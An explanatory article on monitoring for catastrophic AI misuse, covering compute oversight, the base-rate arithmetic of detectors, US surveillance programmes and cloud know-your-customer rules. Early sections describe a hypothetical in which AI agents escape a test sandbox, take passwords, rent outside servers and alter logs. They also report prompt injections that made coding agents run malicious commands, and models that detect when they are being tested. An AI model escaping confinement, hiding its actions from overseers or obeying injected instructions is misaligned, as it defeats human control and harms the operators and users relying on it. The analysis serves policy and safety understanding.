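# Monitoring for catastrophic misuse of AI and computing: detection, defence and civil liberties

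## What catastrophic risk monitoring looks for

Catastrophic risk monitoring means watching for early signs of an event that could kill or disable people, or destroy infrastructure, on the scale of a country or the world. Governments have monitored nuclear material and infectious disease in this way for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, cloud providers and researchers have recently begun to look for similar signs in the use of advanced AI, in the large computing facilities that AI depends on, and in biological research that AI assists. The purpose is to get a warning to someone who can act on it before the harm occurs. Monitoring also costs money, produces false alarms and reduces privacy, and much of this burden falls on people who pose no danger.

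Monitors look for misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a person, group or state to cause harm. Loss of control is an AI system acting outside what its operators authorised, in ways they cannot readily stop. The difference matters because a person who intends harm has to buy things, open accounts and talk to people, and may leave traces while doing so. When an AI system exceeds its authority, there may be no such person to find, and the evidence is in the system's own behaviour.

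In one possible misuse of biology, a small group with some scientific training sets out to start an epidemic. Its members ask an AI model to explain published research and suggest why their laboratory procedures keep failing. They order synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier, grow a virus and release it in a crowded place.

An attack on infrastructure would more likely involve AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A criminal gang or a military unit could direct agents to search for unknown flaws in electricity companies' software, write programs that exploit them, and cut the power to several regions at once.

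As an example of loss of control, suppose a company tells its AI agents to improve a piece of software and confines them to a test environment. Without anyone asking them to, the agents find a way out, collect passwords, rent servers elsewhere and alter the records that would have shown staff what happened.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes attackers who hid instructions in documents and code that AI agents would read. These instructions made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. When such an attack succeeds, an outsider is misusing the agent and the company operating it has lost control of it.

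The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The wider definition is more useful for monitoring, because operators would most want to know about an agent's escape from its test environment while it is happening, even if it lasts only an afternoon and causes no catastrophe.

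### Compute, training, inference and open weights

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight or parameter. During training, the developer feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone asks a question and the model computes an answer.

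Both require processing power, or compute. Engineers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimal points. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main phase of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

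A project of that size is hard to hide from the few companies that supply it. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where one firm has 80% or more of the world market: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for manufacturing leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. The three largest cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, together hold over 60% of their market. In 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosted 15%. A few firms and two governments could therefore observe most very large training runs, if they chose to and had the legal power.

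During inference, a single harmful conversation uses very little compute and is one among an enormous number of harmless ones. It is still observable if the developer keeps the weights private, because every request then passes through computers that the developer or a partner runs, and either of them can examine it.

An open-weight model has no such checkpoint, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. Users can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The United Nations panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a private model and "almost none" for an open-weight one. Open weights also have advantages, since researchers can study them and a hospital or ministry can keep its sensitive data on its own systems.

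How much this gap matters depends on how good the open models are. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the capability. If that estimate holds, developers can monitor the use of a new capability in closed models for roughly a year at most before a similar one is available in open models, where they can't monitor its use.

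Compute may also become a weaker signal. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples, and add that developers can increasingly spread training across separate data centres. Both techniques let less wealthy groups obtain strong models without the conspicuous facility a monitor would look for. Both still require chips, however, and distillation can't advance the frontier because it needs a teacher that already exists.

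### From intention to harm

A harmful project passes through several steps between intention and damage. The steps can overlap, and a group that steals a finished weapon skips some of them, but listing them in order makes it easier to see who could notice what.

| Step | What is observable | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Threats, extremist writing, contact with known groups | Intelligence services, police, acquaintances |
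| Obtaining compute or model access | Chip purchases, cloud contracts, new accounts with an AI company | Chip makers, cloud providers, AI companies |
| Developing a capability | A large training run, repeated questions about a dangerous method | Cloud providers, AI companies |
| Preparing | DNA orders, equipment purchases, probing of a target's network | DNA suppliers, network operators, intelligence services |
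| Acting | A break-in, agents using passwords outside their remit, sometimes nothing at all | The target's security staff, AI companies |
| Spread | Clusters of unusual illness, failures across many systems | Hospitals, public health laboratories, infrastructure operators |

Detecting misuse at an early step leaves the most time to respond, but early steps also have the most innocent explanations. Many customers rent chips, and many students ask why their cell cultures died. A ward full of patients with an unfamiliar disease is much harder to dismiss, but by then the pathogen is already spreading.

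In the pathogen scenario, the AI company has only the conversation, the DNA supplier only the order and the hospital only the patients. The AI company and the supplier may each find nothing alarming in their own records, which is the main argument for letting them combine those records. But whoever holds the combined records would also have a far more intimate picture of every legitimate biologist who uses both services. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the AI company has no conversation to monitor, and detection depends more on the DNA supplier and the hospital.

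A cyberattack on infrastructure can go from the first break-in to widespread failure within minutes, whereas a virus has to be grown and then incubate in its victims. Detection at the "spread" stage can still save many lives in an epidemic, but in an attack on a power grid it mostly helps engineers identify what to repair. The more valuable signals of a grid attack therefore come earlier, when agents are searching for flaws and probing networks.

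Agents that exceed their authority fit the table least well, because the path to harm can begin without anyone intending it. According to Bengio and colleagues, for severe loss of control to occur, a system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine human control and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy it where it had the access and opportunity to do so. Developers can test for capability and propensity before release. Whoever deploys the system can record what it is permitted to do and what it does.

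AI companies hold nearly all of this evidence. The United Nations panel says that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal duties of disclosure. The companies themselves are also becoming less able to see what their systems do. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so staff may struggle to check that oversight.

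### Watching people, machines, facilities and environments

Targeted monitoring means watching a named person, account or facility because of a prior reason for suspicion, as police do when they obtain a warrant for one suspect's messages. Bulk monitoring means collecting or scanning data about everyone in a group to find unknown suspects, as an AI company does when it runs an automated filter over all its users' conversations. Bulk monitoring might find a plotter who has given no cause for suspicion, which targeted monitoring can't do, but it also examines everyone else in the group.

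What a monitor observes matters as much as how many people it covers. Chatbot conversations are among the most personal kinds of data. The United Nations panel cites a figure that one in four touches on health or wellness, so a filter for questions about pathogens must also scan many questions about symptoms, medicines and fears. A chip that reports its location reveals something about its owner's business but very little about anyone's thoughts. Inspectors who visit a data centre or laboratory may learn trade secrets and inconvenience the staff, but they don't enter anyone's home.

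Environmental monitoring shows why these two distinctions are separate. A laboratory that tests a town's sewage for viruses is doing bulk monitoring, because it covers every resident without suspecting any of them. This is also among the least invasive forms, because the sample mixes everyone together and carries no names. A wiretap on one person is targeted but far more invasive for that person.

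A record of which machine ran which job becomes a record about a person once someone joins it to the customer's name and payment details. Joining records this way tends to lead to function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it, and AI makes the joining easier. The United Nations panel warns that building AI into surveillance infrastructure has already expanded the capacity for "population-scale monitoring and societal control". In the extreme case, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some inventions could be so dangerous in private hands that only near-total surveillance would prevent disaster.

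### How serious the risks look in 2026

The evidence on biological weapons is strong about what AI models know but weak about what people could do with that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Safeguards are less common in specialised biological AI tools, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any.

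A would-be attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, then carry out difficult procedures by hand. Some experts think these barriers remain high, and trials of how much AI helps novices have given mixed results. Building a weapon to settle the question would risk breaking national law and international treaties, so researchers test harmless substitutes, and nobody knows exactly how well those results apply to real weapons. By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus was reporting that AI models surpassed PhD-level experts on some measures of biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get around the safeguards. These findings raise the estimate of AI capability but provide little evidence about the physical barriers.

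The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminals and groups with links to states already use AI in their operations, and Bengio and colleagues found that it had so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. They were cautious about attributing a rise in recorded attacks to AI, because better detection could also explain it. AI capabilities then increased sharply. The United Nations panel reports that within weeks of testing in spring 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in the security-focused OpenBSD system for 27 years. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 to 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

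Those Firefox numbers are partly good news, because they count flaws that defenders repaired. It is unresolved whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer probably depends on who gets access first and how quickly operators of old equipment install fixes. The evidence also doesn't show how much more than a long list of software flaws an attacker would need to cause a nationwide blackout.

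Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for severe loss of control but did not have them. They also reported that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others dismiss the whole scenario. Their cut-off date was before the agent incidents of 2026. In July the United Nations panel wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. Part of the apparent conflict arises because "loss of control" can mean either that agents break their instructions in ways people can still stop, which already happens, or that people cannot regain control, which nobody has shown to be close. The harder problem is that some models can now tell when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence on both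 sides.

These three assessments share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Bengio chaired the safety report, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The panel's membership offers some reassurance, because it includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia, and its text reflects a broad consensus among them.

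Governments have to decide on monitoring before most of this is settled. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Monitoring partly addresses the dilemma by gathering some of the missing evidence, but if adopted early it can also become entrenched even if it doesn't work.

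## Why rare threats are hard to detect

Most early warning signs have innocent explanations, so a monitor who notices one has to estimate how likely it is that the person is planning mass harm. That likelihood depends partly on how good the detector is, but more on how rare such planners are. If they are rare enough, even an excellent detector will mostly flag innocent people.

### What a single alarm tells an investigator

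Two rates describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. An investigator with a flagged case on her desk wants a third number, the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. To work that out she also needs the base rate, the share of real threats among everyone examined. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the four:

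$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all people who are planners and trigger the detector. The denominator adds the share who are harmless but also trigger it.

Suppose an AI company has 1.2 billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning mass harm, and its detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 990 of the planners and about 1.2 million other users. Its precision is therefore about 0.08%, meaning that about one in every 1,200 flagged users is planning mass harm.

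Before the flag, the chance that a given user was a planner was one in 1.2 million. The flag raises that chance about a thousandfold, but it is still very low. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch ten more planners but barely change the precision, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise the precision to about 0.8%.

Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same point with an imaginary medical test in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). The test detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly reports it in 1% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 patients and send almost three million healthy people for a biopsy. The disease is 1,200 times as common as the planners in the example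 above.

### Adding a second review

Nobody can investigate 1.2 million people properly, so the obvious next step is a slower, more careful review of the flagged cases. If human reviewers recognise 95% of the planners who reach them and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent people, about 940 planners and 12,000 innocent people remain. Precision rises to about 7%, but the whole system now misses about 60 planners instead of 10.

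Each independent review that flags a person multiplies the odds that they are a planner by the review's sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. That ratio is 990 for the detector and 95 for the reviewers. A third review as good as the second would raise precision to about 88%, so screening in stages appears to solve the base-rate problem.

But the multiplication only works if the reviews make their mistakes independently. The reviewer must be no more likely to wrongly confirm an innocent person the detector has flagged than any other innocent person, which is doubtful when both examine the same conversation. A novelist researching a plague, or a vaccine scientist, may trigger the software and mislead the human for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of the falsely flagged users are like this and the reviewers confirm all of them, while still confirming only 1% of the rest. The reviewers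 then wrongly confirm about 131,000 innocent people, and precision is 0.7% instead of 7%. Adding a third reviewer who also confirmed all of that tenth would leave precision at roughly 0.7%.

A different kind of evidence would help more than another reader of the same text. If the AI company could learn whether the vaccine scientist works at a registered laboratory, or whether the supposed novelist has been ordering DNA, that check would be less likely to repeat the mistakes made in reading the text. But the company would have to combine its records with other organisations', which would reduce legitimate biologists' privacy.

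### When a weak suspicion justifies action

Precision alone doesn't settle whether to act, because a missed pathogen release is far worse than a wasted phone call. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is a real threat, $C_F$ the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $C_M$ the avoidable cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Acting is the cheaper choice when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which rearranges to

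$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The threshold is 50% when the two costs are equal, and it falls towards zero as $C_M$ grows. If a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars and intervening against the wrong person costs 10,000 dollars, the threshold is one in 100 million. That is lower than the base rate of one in 1.2 million, so by this reasoning the company should intervene against every user and doesn't need a detector.

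The algebra is correct, but the costs are wrong, because a trillion dollars is the harm from a successful attack and most planners would fail even if nobody intervened. If one planner in 10,000 would succeed, and the intervention would stop half of those, the avoidable cost per planner is 50 million dollars. The threshold for the 10,000-dollar intervention is then about one in 5,000. In the example, a user flagged once is above that threshold and an unflagged user is well below it. For an arrest that does a million dollars' worth of damage to an innocent person's life, the threshold is about 2%, and only people flagged by two independent reviews would be above it. Even then, the rule would permit about 13 wrongful arrests for each planner caught. Whether the state may do that to 13 people depends on their rights, which can't be settled by adding up costs.

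Investigators' time changes the result further. At ten hours each, 1.2 million flags would occupy more than 6,000 full-time investigators for a year, who would otherwise be following better leads. Suppose that chasing a false alarm has a probability $q$ of making them miss an equally serious plot elsewhere. Then $C_F = c + q\,C_M$, where $c$ covers all the other costs, and the threshold can never fall below $q/(1+q)$, however large $C_M$ is. If $q$ is one in 500, an alarm with a precision of 0.08% isn't worth pursuing at any value of $C_M$, because $C_F$ rises with $C_M$.

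The hunt for two of the September 11 hijackers shows how little attention a real lead can get. In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an associate of known al-Qaeda figures, might be in the United States. According to Jonas and Harper, the FBI assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead before and had 30 days to open a case. Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had entered the country with al-Mihdhar, was listed in the San Diego telephone directory.

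A very large $C_M$ justifies acting on weaker evidence, as long as the next step is cheap and does little harm to the person concerned. A one-in-a-million chance of a real threat might justify a second automated check. A house search has to offer some benefit over the milder steps still available, because its $C_M$ should include only the extra harm it prevents. Relying on the formula is also dangerous in practice. Nobody can measure the harm an unprecedented event would cause, so an official can justify almost any action by choosing a large enough value for $C_M$.

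### Few past cases and opponents who adapt

The 99% and 0.1% in the example were invented. A real developer would have to measure those rates on known cases, and there are hardly any known cases of catastrophic misuse. Jonas and Harper contrast terrorism with credit card fraud, where banks learn from thousands of known examples every year. Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. Marketers can learn from millions of past purchases, yet more than 90% of the people they target still don't buy.

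When there are no past cases to learn from, an analyst can look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper object that everyone is unusual in some way, and that a terrorist can defeat the method by behaving normally. They also describe how Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched American records just after September 11 for people who resembled the hijackers, using criteria that included religion and ethnicity. His search produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers.

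Jonas and Harper treat the Seisint list as a failure, since more than 99% of it was wrong even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how. That judgment seems slightly harsh, because five correct names in 1,200 is tens of thousands of times better than picking Americans at random, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people. The fatal problem is hindsight, because in August 2001 Asher would not have known which characteristics to search for. The other 1,195 people also came under suspicion partly because of their religion.

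The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, came to a similar view of automated tools in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It expected significant rates of false positives even in well-managed programmes, and pointed out that the data mostly concern law-abiding people. It concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", according to press coverage quoted in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008), a computer scientist's blog post. The post also raises the fair question of whether the alternatives do any better, which error rates alone can't answer.

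In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee that responded directly to Jonas and Harper, Taipale (2007) argued that counter-terrorism needs predictive tools, and that features such as tamper-proof audit logs would let existing forms of oversight control them. These authors all wrote long before software could read a conversation and judge what it was about. Modern language models may well have lower false positive rates than a search of shopping and travel records, but they don't make up for the lack of real cases. Developers can write imitation plots to test a detector, but nobody knows how closely these resemble real ones.

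Any measured rate also goes out of date as people adapt. Planners who discover what triggers an alarm can avoid it, while innocent users have no reason to change. If sensitivity in the example fell from 99% to 20%, the detector would catch 200 planners and still flag 1.2 million other people. Keeping the detection rules secret slows this down but makes it harder for outsiders to check the errors. Some attackers are careless, though. The September 11 hijackers opened bank accounts and obtained driving licences in their own names.

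### What bulk telephone records achieved

The best-documented test of bulk monitoring is the US National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the September 11 attacks, the agency obtained nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not their content. Analysts started from a number they had reason to associate with terrorism, rather than scanning all the records for suspicious patterns. They then retrieved that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 100 distinct contacts, the third step would reach a million numbers.

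The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent body within the US government, examined classified files on the programme. Intelligence agencies had listed 54 counter-terrorism successes to which their surveillance contributed, 12 of which involved these telephone records. The Board sorted the 12 by how the records helped, counting some cases more than once.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
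|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped rank leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

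The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway in the programme's defence. That investigation began when the agency, which was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him to New York. The bulk records later supplied a telephone number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. Just Security's *Connecting the Dots* (2014) examines the defenders' reply that this link increased the FBI's interest in Medunjanin. The Board accepted that this was possible, but saw no sign that obtaining the number had required everyone's records.

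The records helped to identify only one suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the agency found an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of funding the group. Moalin provided $8,500, according to the think tank New America. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other open investigations. New America studied the investigations of 225 people in terrorism cases and found that the telephone records had "no discernible impact" on preventing attacks.

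Officials also valued searches of the records that found nothing. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, they said, the records quickly indicated that there was no wider plot involving New York. A negative result can save investigators days of work, but its reliability depends on how likely the search was to detect a real plot. According to Just Security, a review group appointed by the president warned that the programme held only part of the records of a few companies, so an accomplice could easily have been a customer of another company.

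### Bulk data after a first lead

The best argument for bulk data collection is that the data become useful once investigators have a suspect, and Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a known plotter's contacts is also a plotter, instead of one in 1.2 million. The same detector, with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would then have a precision of about 50%. An initial lead raises precision more than any plausible improvement in the software.

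The Board took this argument seriously and identified three advantages of having the records already stored. First, analysts could search them at once, while a legal demand to each telephone company might take days or longer. Second, the agency had five years of call records, while regulations required companies to keep them for only 18 months. Third, analysts could find indirect links between suspects. A suspect might call an unremarkable number that regularly called a second suspect, and investigators who requested only the first suspect's records might never see the connection. The Board added that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can be valuable without ever providing the decisive clue.

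The Board then looked for cases in which speed, history or reach had produced a result that targeted requests could not have produced, and found none. Targeted requests could also be made faster. Between 2003 and 2008, telephone company employees worked inside an FBI unit and answered its demands on the spot. Officials argued that before September 11, bulk records would have shown that al-Mihdhar was calling a Yemeni safe house from San Diego. The Board replied that the NSA was already monitoring the safe house and didn't need a whole country's records to trace the calls. The CIA had known since early 2000 that al-Mihdhar held a US visa but had not told the FBI.

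This is strong evidence that the telephone programme added little to ordinary counter-terrorism. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a tool that proves decisive once in 50 years would probably also go seven years without a success. But such a tool would look the same as a useless one for decades, and the database would hold everyone's records throughout. The Board argued that a programme with such broad harms needs strong evidence that it works.

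### Section 702 and surveillance that starts from a target

The Board has been much more favourable to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. In 2014 it unanimously approved its report on the programme. A news story from that July, *Oversight board that condemned NSA phone surveillance says PRISM is legal*, quotes the Board's explanation that the programme consists "entirely of targeting individual persons" and does not collect communications in bulk. The targeting still affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, and the agencies also acquire the messages of Americans who communicate with them.

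By 2023 the Board had split along party lines. Its majority concluded that Section 702 made the country safer and called it "highly valuable" against cyberattacks and terrorism, as Lawfare reports, but it also found "actual intrusions" on privacy. The two Republican members rejected many of the majority's recommendations. According to *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, no member wanted the programme to end or Congress to renew it unchanged.

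Much of the dispute is about a second use of the data, in which the FBI searches the stored messages for information about Americans. The FBI has admitted to improper searches about people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. It ran more than 57,000 searches for Americans' information in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In April 2026 the Board's staff warned that too few searches could cause the FBI to miss threats. The worry is reasonable, but the warning is much weaker evidence than an actual threat missed after the searches fell would be.

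The government defends Section 702 by saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That figure measures how much analysts use the material, but not what they would have missed without it. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines* (2026) also credits the programme with locating key plotters in the Middle East and Africa, leading to arrests and military action by partner countries. If this is correct, Section 702, which starts with chosen foreign targets, has produced the kind of results that the telephone records never did.

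Most of the supporting details are classified, so the public depends on an independent body to check them. The Board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. It has had only one member since 2025, and critics dismissed the 2026 staff report for that reason. The law lapsed in June 2026, although Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported in November that collection could continue until March 2027 while Congress argued over renewal.

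## Identifying cloud customers and large training runs

The American telephone records covered almost everyone who made a call, but very few organisations have enough chips to train a leading AI model. A cloud provider already knows from its billing which of its customers have that many.

A short formula gives the number of chips that a training run needs:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

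NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, completing $10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, and few firms have that many to rent out.

A provider could detect almost every large training run on its own machines with few false alarms. But the number of chips doesn't distinguish a model for designing medicines from one for designing toxins, so a detector of large runs can have very low precision for dangerous ones.

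### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and who owns or controls them, before and during service. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require similar know-your-customer (KYC) checks from companies that rent out compute. They argued that controls on renting can be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also wanted officials to keep adjusting the amount of compute that triggers the checks, so that they applied mainly to developers of the most advanced models.

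In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Before supplying a foreign company, a provider would have had to collect its name, address, means of payment, email addresses and telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which it used the account, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024). The provider would also have had to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024) says this duty would also have covered owners who joined later.

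Next, the provider would have had to decide whether the job was large enough to report. The proposal called for a report to the government whenever a foreign customer's transaction "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that might assist cyberattacks. The word "could" makes this hard to judge. If officials had set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, 5,000 H100s would have taken about 19 months to reach it, so the provider would have had to guess how long the customer would stay. Finally, the provider would have had to keep records and certify each year that its own checks and those of its foreign resellers met the standard. Resellers needed the same checks because the provider may never deal directly with the users they sell to.

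Checks like these can expose a false name or a hidden owner. They are much less effective against a real company whose directors falsely describe their project as harmless. Even then, investigators who later had a lead could use the records to quickly learn who had paid for the chips.

The proposal had a large gap if its purpose was to find dangerous projects anywhere. Providers would not have had to verify customers whose accounts belonged to Americans, unless a foreign owner joined the account or someone resold the service abroad, so a violent group in Ohio could have rented chips without a check. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the duty to report training runs.

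### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American policy on rented compute then focused on China. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered there, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Malaysia was the most important location.

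BIS had begun to address this in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made some export licences conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. On 16 November it released a much broader interim final rule. Interim final rules take effect before officials have considered public comments, and this one came into force on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register.

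The rule is meant to deny compute to companies from certain countries, not to detect dangerous projects. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS cited the danger that advanced compute would speed up work on weapons of mass destruction or help attackers disrupt infrastructure. But whether the rule applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much compute it uses. A Malaysian data centre might therefore need a licence to help a Chinese company train a model that reads X-rays, though it would not need one under this test to serve a German company that was secretly designing a pathogen.

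The covered customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Checking them involves two layers of business:

1. The foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. The company supplying the chips obtains evidence of those checks and must be able to give it to BIS.

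A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, covered companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of combined chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Without that presumption, suppliers would have a good reason not to ask data centres for this information.

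The checks also have to cover more than the company that signs the contract. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a Singapore firm's use of rented chips to train models for a Chinese company also counts, as does providing models to a Chinese company.

These duties continue after the sale. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that serving covered companies above the threshold later will require one. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the hardware, even if the chips stay where they are. The data centre's operator is responsible for that transfer even if someone else imported the chips.

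An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among connected sites, because BIS adds together the compute at "linked data centres". These centres have networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", according to the rule as quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or reduce the service.

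The rule's main use-based exemption covers compute that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new text or images don't qualify. Katten found that the exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. The exemption may also be hard to police, because two of the Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia, Alibaba and ByteDance, run large shopping or video services and also build advanced AI models.

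The new test does not cover chips in the United States, because they have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers renting American servers, while the 2026 rule covers certain foreign customers renting servers abroad. Neither would require a provider to identify ordinary American customers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports.

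### Early effects and the dispute over legal authority

Companies have reacted more strongly than the text requires. NVIDIA paused some orders from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until officials explained how to get licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* describes sellers telling specialised AI cloud companies to drop all Chinese customers if they want more chips. A small Chinese software firm far below the threshold could lose its service, since a seller that faces penalties for a mistake has little reason to keep a doubtful customer.

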